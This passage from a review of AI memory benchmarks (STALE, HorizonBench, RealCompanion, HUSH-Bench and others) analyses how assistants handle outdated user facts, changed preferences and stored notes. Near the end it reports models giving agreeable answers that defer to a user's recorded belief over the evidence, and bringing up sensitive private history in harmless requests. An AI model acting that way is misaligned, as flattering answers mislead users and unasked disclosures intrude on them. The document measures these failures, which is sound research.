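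The software therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks whether the draft reply suits each new value. For each change, it must quote two dated entries from the history, with the new value's entry later than the old one's. A model rewrites the draft if it still depends on an old value.

This raised the overall score to 73.6%, with 80.5% and 75.5% on unprompted questions. A comparison with the same evidence and number of model calls, but no list of changes, scored 69.2%. So most of the improvement over Claude's original drafts came from reviewing them carefully, with or without the list. The full process took six extra model calls and cost about $0.34 per case.

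The check on quotations and dates can't determine whether one fact replaces another. Sun and He ran it on 290 pairs in which the later statement did not supersede the earlier one, and all 290 passed. A message about a scorpion in a boot would also pass, because it is real and comes after the message about Portland. Catching that mistake depends on the model that proposes the changes.

### Facts that still hold

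All 400 of STALE's cases contain a change, so a system that distrusted every old fact would do well on it. Replying "that may no longer be true" to every direct question would be enough to pass nearly all of them. In everyday use, the same system would keep asking Marta whether she is still vegetarian. Chao and colleagues did not measure how often CUPMEM retires facts that remain true, although they acknowledge that wrong updates could override a user's valid preferences.

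Sun and He did measure this for their own software. On a separate set of cases, it detected 35 of 40 real changes and rewrote the reply as though something had changed in 7 of 237 cases where nothing had. But it also often added a question to confirm a fact it could not verify. Counting these questions, it altered about 80% of replies that needed no correction. Between 56% and 94% of the added questions were unnecessary, depending on which model judged them. Switching off the questions reduced the alterations to 3% and lowered the STALE score only from 73.6% to 72.3%, which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

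Two other test sets deliberately include this problem. *PACMI* (2026) has 100 cases in which a change affects one memory and then another that depends on it. Each case also includes a related memory that remains valid, so a system can lose points for discarding too much. *MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, is the question set that Bao and colleagues used. One of its tasks tests whether a system notices that an old answer has become uncertain, as with the home of the user with the scorpion.

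*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests situations in which newer information should not always replace older information. It has 12 simulated users, each with about 52 sessions and 124 questions, which cover three situations. A true update, such as a new job, replaces an old fact. A false contradiction conflicts with a fact that can't change, such as a birthplace. Conditional preferences are all true but apply at different times, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. Unlike in STALE, the users state every update outright.

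| System | True updates: right memory in top three | True updates: correct answers | False contradictions: correct answers | Conditional preferences: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 78.4% | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Memobase | 59.3% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Letta | 53.9% | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| MemOS | 55.5% | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| A-Mem | 52.1% | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
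| Mem0 | 20.0% | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |

No system correctly answered even half of the questions about true updates, although users had announced those updates, so subtlety is only part of what makes STALE difficult. LangMem was best at true updates and worst, or joint worst, at everything else. A system that favours the latest statement would produce this pattern, since it would also accept a false birthplace and treat evening milk as a replacement for morning coffee. But Mem0 did badly on both updates and contradictions, so a system that is weak on one isn't necessarily strong on the other.

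LangMem's errors on updates resemble LightMem's in STALE. LangMem retrieved the right memory for 78.4% of the update questions but answered only 49.7% correctly. For most of the other systems, the larger problem was that the right memory was not among the top three retrieved.

The questions about false contradictions are harder to interpret. If a user names Leeds as their birthplace in one session and York in a later one, a reader can tell that one of them is wrong but not which. Tao and colleagues always count the earlier statement as true, though the most helpful reply might be to point out the discrepancy. When asked whether the history contained conflicting statements, even the best system was right only 25% of the time. MemOS had the highest average across the three situations, and one of the seven researchers works for MemTensor, which develops it.

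Some old facts become true again. The cyclist's leg will heal, and the assistant should then stop planning around the injury. STALE does not test this, because each case contains only one change and each question is dated to a time when the new state should still apply. CUPMEM archives stale notes instead of deleting them, so the information about cycling would still be there. But the system has to reactivate it, and few users announce that they have gone back to normal. *EvalMem* includes such rollbacks in a test of changing user states. All seven memory systems scored lower on this test than on LoCoMo, by 7.3 points on average. The cases involving a rollback were the hardest group, with 47.3% correct.

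## Preferences that change after life events: HorizonBench

It is easy to predict that a user with a broken leg can't cycle to work, but harder to predict how a life event will change their tastes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, in which the assistant responds with probing questions. She becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but doesn't tell the assistant. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that responds with more questions is following a preference she stated earlier but no longer holds.

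This case would not count as an implicit conflict in STALE, because a chief executive can still enjoy Socratic discussion. Her new job only makes the old preference doubtful, so the assistant has to judge what she probably wants now, and even a sensible judgement can be wrong.

### How the test changes a preference

HorizonBench (revised November 2026) has 360 simulated users and 4,245 questions. Each user has a six-month history of about 159 conversations and 163,000 tokens. Roughly three-quarters of the conversations involve emotional support, shared storytelling or romance, so the users are more like people on companion apps than office workers.

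The software that generates these histories keeps a hidden record of each user's preferences, with links between related ones, such as diet, restaurants and evenings out. If uₜ stands for the preferences at conversation t, they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, but a life event ℓₜ can change some of them:

uₜ = f(uₜ₋₁, ℓₜ)

A changed preference becomes a question in three steps:

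1. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, the software picks two to five linked preferences, and a language model invents an event and a clearly different new value for each preference.
2. A short conversation mentions the event without the new preferences. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes express them.
3. Once a preference has not come up for 30 days, the software can test it. It generates a situation where the preference matters and five possible replies, one of which suits the user's current preference. If the preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies suits the old one.

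In one example, a user who liked encouragement in the form of stories in September prefers step-by-step plans by November. She then wants help before speaking in public. The candidate replies include a story, a three-step plan, quick tips and gentle empathy. Any of them would be reasonable for a stranger, so the correct choice depends on this user's current preference.

About 41% of the questions concern preferences that have not changed, so a system that assumed every preference was out of date would lose points on them. The same system would do well on STALE.

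### Preferences before and after real events

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often life events should change preferences. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and chose six preferences it might affect. They rated those six before the experience and again at the next survey.

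Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% changed two to five of the six preferences by at least three points. The researchers set the generator's rate at 15%, which is within the margin of error for that figure (13.2% to 21.9%). The share depends heavily on the threshold for a change, and would have been 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four.

In the events that met the three-point threshold, an average of 2.6 of the six preferences moved that far. Preferences that moved that far made up only about 8% of all those that participants had linked to events, excluding events that moved just one preference or all six. If Marta tells her assistant about an ordinary new experience, the assistant would usually be right to leave its notes on her tastes unchanged.

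The study is a limited guide to how people change. Ratings also drift when nothing happens. Cancelled events could have shown by how much, but the estimate excludes them. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and almost all were under 40. Experiences planned for the next two weeks also tend to matter less than a promotion or a bereavement, so major events may change preferences more often.

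In HorizonBench, the ratings helped to set how often preferences change and by how much, but a language model chose what each preference changed to. The human data therefore don't show, for example, that new chief executives tend to want direct frameworks.

### A weak pull towards the old preference

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. When models answered incorrectly on questions that offered the old preference, they chose it 29.2% of the time. They would have chosen it 25% of the time if they had picked evenly among the four wrong replies.

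Both effects are small. An average model would get about 749 of 1,000 questions about changed preferences wrong. It would choose the old preference in about 219 of those, roughly 30 more than if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. The models also failed 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences, so most of HorizonBench's difficulty must come from something other than changes in preferences.

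The pull of the old preference also depends on which model generated the questions:

| Question generator | Questions | Accuracy on changed minus unchanged preferences | Old preference as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | −2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | −2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | −2.5 points | 24.6% |

Nearly all the excess comes from o3's questions, which are less than a quarter of the total. On the other questions, the models chose the old preference about as often as the other wrong replies. The drop in accuracy is similar in all three sets, so it is better evidence that change makes the questions slightly harder.

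The 25% baseline also assumes that the wrong replies are equally plausible. If an old preference matches what most people would want, a model might choose it without finding it in the history. A fairer baseline would be how often the same models choose that reply when they can't see the history.

In other versions of the test, the old preference made up a larger share of wrong answers. For o3's questions, Li and colleagues reworded the messages in which users expressed their preferences. The share rose to 49.7% when users stated their preferences plainly and to 58.8% when they only hinted at them. Oddly, making the preferences clearer and making them vaguer both raised the share. In a set of shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the share was 47.7% and accuracy was 5.7 points lower on changed preferences. The problem can therefore appear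 without a long delay.

### Questions that five models had to fail

The researchers gave each candidate question to five models without the user's full history and kept it only if all five chose a wrong reply. This removes questions that a model could answer from common sense, but it also makes the remaining ones unusually hard.

Five models guessing at random would all be wrong about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidate questions passed the filter, so the models must often have picked the right reply without knowing the user. The filter discarded those questions and kept the ones where another reply looked better. A model that ignores the history and picks the reply that seems best in general will therefore tend to score below chance.

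This probably explains much of why ten of the 25 models scored below 20%, including seven of the eight from OpenAI. GPT-5 scored 13.5%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from 2024, scored 32.5%. Using outdated preferences can't be the main reason for GPT-5's low score, because it scored only 15.4% when preferences hadn't changed. A more likely reason is that GPT-5 often chose replies by their general appeal and judged appeal similarly to the models in the filter, two of which were also from OpenAI.

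Li and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which kept questions that at least three of the five models had failed. Average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The best score in the main test, 52.8%, therefore comes from questions chosen to be difficult and is a poor guide to how often an assistant would misjudge its users.

With the looser filter, the drop on changed preferences was almost the same, at 2.5 points, but the old preference made up 54.3% of wrong answers. When the other wrong replies are easy to reject, the old preference may be the main one that still misleads a model. The 29.2% in the main test could therefore understate the old preference's share of errors in easier, more ordinary situations.

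### One sentence that states the change

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models fail to work out the new preference. It tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions whose histories contained both the old preference and the life event. The models answered each question with the full history and then with only the relevant conversations, which reduced the median input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In a third condition, the conversation about the event also included a sentence in which the user stated the new preference outright.

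| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra: correct | Chose the old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Chose the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the change then raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. With only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra had chosen the old preference in 76 cases, and it answered 33 of these correctly once the sentence was added.

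The sentence stating the change in preference helped GPT-6 Astra most when the life event was the only other evidence of it. On these 109 questions, the sentence raised the model's score from 20.2%, about what guessing would achieve, to 46.8%. On the other 91 questions, where a later conversation also expressed the new preference, the score rose from 35.2% to 51.6%.

To check whether the extra text alone raised scores, the researchers replaced the sentence with a remark about clearing out an email inbox. GPT-6 Astra's score hardly changed, but Gemini 4 Argon's rose by 4.6 points, almost half of what it gained from the real sentence on the same questions. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 16.9 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 6.7. The evidence that the information itself helped is therefore much stronger for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini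 4 Argon, which may have gained only five or six points from it.

Besides announcing a change, the added sentence names the preference that the question tests and gives its current value. Restating an unchanged preference in the same way might help just as much. Comparing the two would show how much of the gain comes from making updates easier and how much from making preferences easier to pick up from conversation in general.

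Even when the new preference was stated explicitly, GPT-6 Astra answered about half of the questions incorrectly. It could usually identify the preference that an individual reply expressed (81.6% of the time in a separate check), but it often didn't choose the reply that matched what the user had just asked for. Better inference from life events would not fix those errors.

### Why better search does not help

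In HorizonBench, every model was less accurate with retrieved text than with the full history. This was true whether Li and colleagues supplied passages that shared words with the question, passages close to it in meaning, or the most recent messages. Mem0 roughly matched the full history but did not improve on it.

The chief executive's case suggests why. Her question about being respected or liked resembles her earlier philosophical discussions more than the news of her promotion, so a search will tend to return the discussions. Even if it also finds the promotion, the model still has to work out how the promotion affects the reply she wants. In the experiment with 200 questions, supplying all the relevant conversations, as a perfect search would, did not raise accuracy.

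The two newer models were less accurate when they answered from written notes. In this condition, they first summarised the relevant past conversations in up to 400 words, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. They then answered from the notes and the current conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% (5.5 points lower than when it read the past conversations directly) and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0% (16 points lower). Gemini 4 Argon also chose the old preference more often with notes (31.5% against 23.5%), while GPT-6 Astra chose it slightly less often (35.0% against 38.0%).

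The models wrote their notes without seeing the question. A model might record that the user had become a chief executive and liked Socratic discussion, but not whether one affected the other. Similarly, after Marta moves to the school, her assistant could correctly update her job and working hours but keep recommending the quiet, solitary hobbies she enjoyed when she slept during the day. She might still enjoy them, so automatically deleting the note about them would also be risky.

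### Whether the event reveals the new preference

Li and colleagues tested whether people could infer the new preference from the life event, since the models' low scores would mean little if nobody could. For 60 of the questions, three annotators saw the user's profile, the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and chose from the same five possible preferences. The majority agreed with the answer key on 86.7% of the questions, and on 83.3% of those where the event was the only evidence.

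So the intended preference is usually the best of the five, given the event. But the annotators had an easier task than the models. They knew which preference was in question and had the conversation about the event in front of them, so they didn't have to notice that a promotion might affect how someone likes to discuss philosophy. They also chose between short descriptions of preferences instead of full replies.

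Those replies are a second source of uncertainty. During development, annotators found that some did not express the intended preference and others were near-copies of each other. The researchers fixed these faults, but in the final version GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon still disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of individual replies. If a single annotator is right about the preference 85% of the time, and a reader matches it to the right reply 82% of the time, the combined accuracy would be around 70%. This estimate is rough, because the replies are easier to tell apart when all five are shown together. Compared with 70%, Gemini 4 Argon's 58% with the relevant conversations is fairly good, while GPT-6 Astra's 27% is still poor.

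Ambiguous events don't explain most of the failures. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the answer key, the original 25 models still averaged 29.9% with the full history. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%.

The events in HorizonBench probably point to preference changes more clearly than real events do, because the model that invented each event had to make it a plausible cause of the planned changes. The benchmark also includes far more change than the survey suggests, with 59% of its questions about changed preferences, so an assistant tuned to do well on it might drop real users' preferences too readily. Its multiple-choice format also gives no credit for asking the user when unsure, as a person could ask the new chief executive whether she wanted a discussion or a recommendation.

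### Interests that persist or fade

Some preferences fade without any obvious event. *PersonaMem-v3* includes data on this from social media, based on more than a million actions such as likes, saves and skips over 30 days. The researchers traced 1,554 sustained interests across 200 users:

| Pattern over 30 days | Share of interests |
|---|---|
| Reinforced: the user keeps returning to the subject | 77% |
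| Diminishing: activity fades | 13% |
| Emerging: activity grows | 8% |
| Bursty: a short spike | 1% |

About three-quarters of the users' interests persist over a month and one in five grows or fades, but these figures may not hold for individual people because the users are synthetic. The data come from an earlier Meta project, which Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) describe in *GISTBench*. To protect privacy, they pooled the histories of at least ten people with similar interests, shuffled the actions to break up patterns over time, and drew each synthetic user's activity at random from the pool.

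Pooling probably makes interests look more stable than they are. If one person loses interest in baking as another takes it up, the combined record shows a steady interest in baking. The rises and falls are also hard to interpret, since they could reflect trends across the group or chance in the sampling. Fostiropoulos and colleagues compared the pooled users with 593 real individuals and found that models ranked similarly on both, but this doesn't test whether the pooled histories change as a real person's would. So the percentages are weak evidence of how long anyone's interests last. They also concern what people look at online, which may change at a different rate from how they like an assistant to talk to them.

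PersonaMem-v3 also tested whether models keep using interests that have expired, such as planning a cruise or arranging to ship a car. GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated interest in 25.7% of cases when it used a summary of the user that it had updated while reading the history. With Mem0, whose search can return relevant but outdated facts, the rate was 51.4%. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, which searched the user's files themselves, relied on outdated interests in 37–40% of cases.

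The running summary did well on this test, although the notes in HorizonBench lowered accuracy. Once a cruise is over, the assistant can answer well just by not mentioning it, and a summary that drops old plans makes that easier. In HorizonBench, the chief executive's assistant has to stop using Socratic discussion and also work out what she wants instead, which may not be in a summary of her past conversations.

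## Memory in real companion conversations: RealCompanion

Most of the tests so far use questions written to require information about the user's past. They show what a system does when it needs memory, but not how often real conversations need it. *RealCompanion*, released by researchers at Quis Lab in October 2026, uses messages that ten people sent to an AI companion for their own purposes. In a random sample of these messages, 3.4% needed information from outside the current conversation thread.

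### Ten people and one companion

The ten histories each cover 36 to 120 days and together contain 27,218 messages, about half of them from the companion. The app gives the companion a name, a mood and an outfit, and adds daily streaks and mini-games to an open chat. People mostly send greetings, accounts of their day and running jokes. The companion wrote first on about half of the active days. The shortest history has 115 messages and the longest has 12,627. The two longest contain 73% of all messages, so an average over messages mostly reflects two people.

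All ten people consented to research use and publication. The app operator's ethics committee approved the release, but no independent board reviewed it. A model rewrote every message to replace names and other identifiers, and the researchers shifted the dates. The conversations still include illness, family trouble and distress, because a test without them would reward replies that ignore what the person said. The rewriting may have changed words that a search would have matched, but the researchers did not measure this.

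### How the researchers decided that a reply needed memory

A language model first identified what each message referred to and whether that information was in the current thread, a fact about the user, an earlier exchange, something the companion had done, or nowhere. The next step checked the cited evidence against the original messages and discarded whatever they did not support. Fixed rules then classified the message, a model wrote a reference reply from the remaining evidence, and a final check compared the two. The steps after the first could remove references to the past but not add them, so mistakes in checking tend to make such references look rarer than they are.

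In one case, a user writes that "julian is my exact standard". A good reply depends on knowing that the user had mentioned a crush on Julian and praised his smile and hugs on earlier days. In another, a user who is going without make-up says they dislike cosmetics, as they mentioned the day before. The researchers also labelled this case as needing memory, although the message repeats the fact, so a companion that had forgotten it could still reply well. Of the 404 cases with this label, only 167 had a reference reply that used the earlier evidence.

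The label is also too narrow because it depends on what a message refers to. Marta's question about walking in Portugal doesn't mention her father's care, so the first step could easily classify it as needing nothing from the past. The same could happen with STALE's injured cyclist. The 3.4% therefore better reflects how often people refer to their past than how often it matters.

### A sample for rates and a sample for comparisons

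The proportional sample contains 1,169 user messages, drawn from all ten people without regard to whether the messages needed memory. Forty did, or 3.4% (95% interval 2.5% to 4.6%). One person identified the cases where the previous ten messages already contained the needed information. Excluding those cases left 15 messages, or 1.3%.

Forty cases are too few for comparing methods, so the researchers searched the remaining messages for more and kept 364, which form the enriched sample. Because they selected these messages for needing memory, the sample can't be used to estimate how common such messages are. Pooling the two samples would raise the rate to 26%, but only because of the added cases.

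The search covered 11,369 messages and found a verified need for memory in 3.2% of them, or 1.7% on a more conservative rereading. These figures support the view that references to the distant past are rare in these conversations. They are not a fully independent check, because the search used the same first step and would miss whatever that step misses.

### Longer relationships

Three of the ten people had no cases in either sample that needed memory, and under the stricter definition five had none. The researchers conclude that the need for memory depends on the depth of the relationship.

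The proportional sample supports this only weakly. The four people with the shortest histories had no cases in 127 messages, but among the others the rate does not rise steadily with history length. The person with 420 messages in total had 2 cases in 35 sampled messages (5.7%), the person with 2,918 had 3 in 185 (1.6%), and the person with 12,627 had 17 in 286 (5.9%).

The trend is clearer when the cases from the wider search are included, since that search covered nearly all the other user messages. There were 1.5 cases per 1,000 messages in the four shortest histories, 4.5 in the next two, 12 in the next two and 17 in the two longest. However, a long history contains more to refer to, and people who write thousands of messages may talk differently from the start. Comparing each person's early and late messages would help separate these explanations from a deepening relationship.

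### How far back the evidence lay

When a message did need memory, the furthest piece of evidence was typically 2,157 messages back (the median), and even the nearest was typically 450 back. The researchers calculated how often a window of recent text would have contained everything the reply needed:

| Tokens before the message | Share of cases with all the evidence |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.109 |
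| 32,000 | 0.248 |
| 128,000 | 0.453 |
| 200,000 | 0.567 |
| 400,000 | 0.782 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 |

The last figure was certain in advance because the longest history has about 842,000 tokens. Eight of the ten histories fit into 128,000 tokens, so all the failures at that size come from the two longest, for which the window held the evidence in only about a third of cases. A current model with a million-token window could fit any of these histories in its window, although the calculation doesn't test whether the model would use the right part.

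Finding the needed messages is also difficult at these distances. Taking the latest five messages finds a needed one in 95.9% of all cases with evidence, because most replies depend on what was just said. In the cases that need memory, it succeeds only 2.2% of the time, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well a method handles them. A search for shared words succeeds in 24.8% of these cases.

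### Why 96% of the benefit went elsewhere

The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash reply to each message with different amounts of context, and a second Gemini model scored from 0 to 2 how well the reply matched the reference. In the proportional sample, replacing the last three messages with exactly the messages behind the reference reply raised the average score by 0.108. They split this gain into two parts:

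Δ = πγ₁ + (1 − π)γ₀

Here π is the share of messages that need memory, γ₁ is the average gain on those messages, and γ₀ is the average gain on the rest. With the measured values,

0.034 × 0.125 + 0.966 × 0.107 ≈ 0.004 + 0.104 = 0.108

so 96% of the benefit fell on replies that needed no memory. They improved because the selected context also contained the recent messages that mattered most for the reply.

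The 96% is almost entirely due to how rarely messages need memory. The gain per message was similar in both groups, and 96.6% of the messages were in the second. On the 167 cases where the reference reply used older evidence, the gain was much larger (0.455). Memory can therefore help a lot when a reply depends on it, but that help barely changes an average over ordinary conversation. A company that measured only the average could credit its memory system with gains that came from choosing recent messages well.

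The condition with no context also directly checks for invented memories, which ES-MemEval did not do. In RealCompanion, the judge looked for details about the past that the user's message had not supplied, whether true or false. It found none in 1,533 replies from Gemini 3 Flash without context. This is good evidence that a newer model can avoid such inventions in single replies, though the result may not hold for other models, and a long emotional conversation is more likely to prompt them.

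When given earlier messages, the same model often mentioned the past unnecessarily. On 120 messages that referred to nothing earlier, it brought up a past detail in 54.2% of replies when given the last ten messages and 60.8% when given ten retrieved ones. Many of these mentions may have been harmless, since the detail could have come from moments before. A model that had to decide in advance when to search, based on each message and the three before it, identified only 6 of the 40 messages that needed memory and wrongly flagged 40 that didn't.

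### Portraits of the ten users

The researchers also gave each person's history to agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents wrote a profile of stated facts and a persona, which interprets the person's character and life. Each agent did this three times per person. In the table, recall is the share of the reference persona that a system recovered, precision is the share of the system's entries that matched the reference, and F1 combines the two.

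| System | Persona: recall | Persona: precision | Persona: F1 | Profile: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Precision is low mostly because the systems add entries that are not in the reference personas, including ten or eleven extra personality traits per person. The researchers conclude that the systems invent details beyond what people reveal. Their appendix undermines this, because it shows that the software used to build the reference personas cut off its evidence after a fixed length. For the four longest histories, the software had found support for 83–94% of the extra traits before the cut. Many of the supposed inventions were therefore probably reasonable readings.

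Other errors are more convincing. In every run, the systems missed 40–50% of the people, pets and other named things in the reference profiles. For 30–38% of the personas' ratings on five broad personality traits, at least one of a system's three runs disagreed with the reference. Every wrong rating was off by one level, such as medium instead of high. The systems also missed most of the demographic details, but largely because the scoring required identical wording, so a correct paraphrase of someone's job got no credit.

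The reference may also be inaccurate about the participants. Models generated it and the researchers reviewed it, but the participants never did. A later audit judged 3,378 profile claims and found 455 unsupported. The agents also did not always work from the full text. All three systems read the longest history in parts, and on the second longest, most of Claude's persona agents answered from a summary of 17,000 to 38,000 tokens.

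### Irrelevant notes and agreeable answers

When most messages need nothing from the past, an assistant with memory has many chances to use it where it doesn't belong. Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 53% for irrelevant notes leaking into replies, counting a case as failed if any one of three replies was at fault. Counting a single reply per case, the median is about 28%. The judge was also somewhat strict, as a human who checked a sample found that about a third of the replies it had failed for leakage were acceptable. Failure rates ranged from 4.0% for GPT-5.2 to 91.0% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

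A second set of 200 cases tested whether notes make models more agreeable. The notes recorded a user's belief or self-image, and the question called for an objective answer. Suppose Marta's notes say she is convinced that the body adapts fully to night work within a month. If she asks about the health effects of long-term night shifts, the assistant should give her the evidence, even if it contradicts her belief. The median failure rate was 97.8% over three replies and about 87% with one. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, at 59% over three replies and 36% with one.

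Models are agreeable even without memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues removed the notes, five models still failed about 30% of these cases on average. The judge still had the notes, so it may have counted some chance agreement as deference. In a separate check on 50 cases, replacing the notes with another case's cut failure rates to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model. Both checks indicate that the particular notes caused much of the problem. As with leakage, the checks don't show how often the problem occurs in daily use.

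Withholding notes reduces these failures but also removes useful notes. The researchers tried supplying only notes whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0% to 60%, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and agreeable answers from 88% to 14%. But in cases where the notes should have helped, failures rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the notes had smaller effects. Leakage fell to 31%, failures to use helpful notes rose from 19% to 27%, and agreeableness hardly changed. A note about Marta's belief is relevant to her question about night shifts, so a relevance filter will let it through, and the answering model has to treat it as her opinion.

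### Sensitive history in harmless requests

Even a true and relevant memory may be unwelcome. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HUSH-Bench*, wrote 2,400 harmless requests for ten fictional users, each paired with a history that contained one marked sensitive disclosure. Every request could be answered well without it. GPT-5.4 scored from 0 to 100 how far each reply used past information that the user had neither mentioned nor asked for:

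| Model | No memory | Full history | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemU | Mem0 with a restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 26.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 70.9 | 51.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 83.0 | 57.4 | 71.7 | 79.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 82.2 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 81.4 | 0.1 |

In one case, a user wants a quiet solo outing to clear her head. Her stored memories mention a spot by the water near her mother's old house, where she goes to reflect on her mother's life. With MemU, all four models suggested going there, and their replies scored between 96 and 99. Some users would find that intrusive, but others might expect it from a companion that knows them. In another case, which is harder to defend, a user asks for a relaxed Saturday plan to "feel like myself again", and the reply brings up their LGBTQ support group.

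The score counts both as the same fault because it measures compliance with one cautious policy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people and cultures differ on this. Human annotators largely agreed with the scores, but they applied the same policy, and no user said whether a reply was unwelcome. The results are strong evidence that models readily use private history without being asked, but weaker evidence that doing so causes harm.

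Filtering out the sensitive disclosure itself would not have solved the problem. The three memory systems returned it in only 23–30% of cases, and scores were about the same whether or not they did. They often returned other private details instead.

The last column shows that adding one sentence urging restraint to the prompt brought the scores back to almost zero. This doesn't show that the sentence is a good remedy, because a model that ignored its memory completely would do equally well on requests that don't need it. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to ignore memories by default, useful personalisation suffered.

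Permission also had a strong effect. In 200 pairs of requests per model, Xu and colleagues added a sentence inviting the assistant to use what the user had shared earlier. Use of the disclosure rose by 27 to 41 points, and the models went further beyond what the request called for, for example by adding unnecessary private details. The judge's helpfulness ratings changed by less than one point, but the researchers had chosen requests that didn't need the disclosure, so permission may still help with other requests.

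### Real people and simulated histories

A simulated history can't show how often people need memory, because its author decides that. Memora's simulated users mention facts so that the test can include questions about them, whereas RealCompanion's participants had no test in mind. Its ten participants show that in some real conversations almost no message requires memory of the distant past, but ten people are too few to establish a typical rate. The interval of 2.5% to 4.6% covers only the uncertainty from sampling these people's messages and doesn't account for how they differ from other companion users. People who bring work or long projects to a general assistant might refer back much more often.

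Large simulated tests also cover fewer people than their question counts suggest. HUSH-Bench's 2,400 requests come from only ten invented people, and RealCompanion has the same number of real participants. Simulated tests do give researchers more control. Xu and colleagues could change a single sentence and compare the replies, and HorizonBench's software makes the preference changes itself, so their timing is known. In a real history, a participant may have lost interest in something months ago without saying so, and neither the researchers nor the companion could tell.

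*RealCompanion* describes AlpsBench, which combines some of these strengths by using 2,500 long sequences of real exchanges with a general assistant. But a language model wrote its test questions, so the benchmark also can't show when real users need an assistant to remember their past.

Because so few messages in RealCompanion need memory, its misuse matters more. Of 1,000 messages like those in the proportional sample, 34 would need memory and 966 would not. If an assistant made an unwelcome reference to the past in 5% of the 966, there would be about 48 intrusions, compared with 34 messages where memory could have helped. The 5% is hypothetical, and the real rate can't be estimated from PersistBench or HUSH-Bench because their cases were selected to test for misuse. Researchers could study how people reacted when the companion brought up their past, since RealCompanion's published histories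 include reworded versions of the companion's original replies and what each person wrote next.
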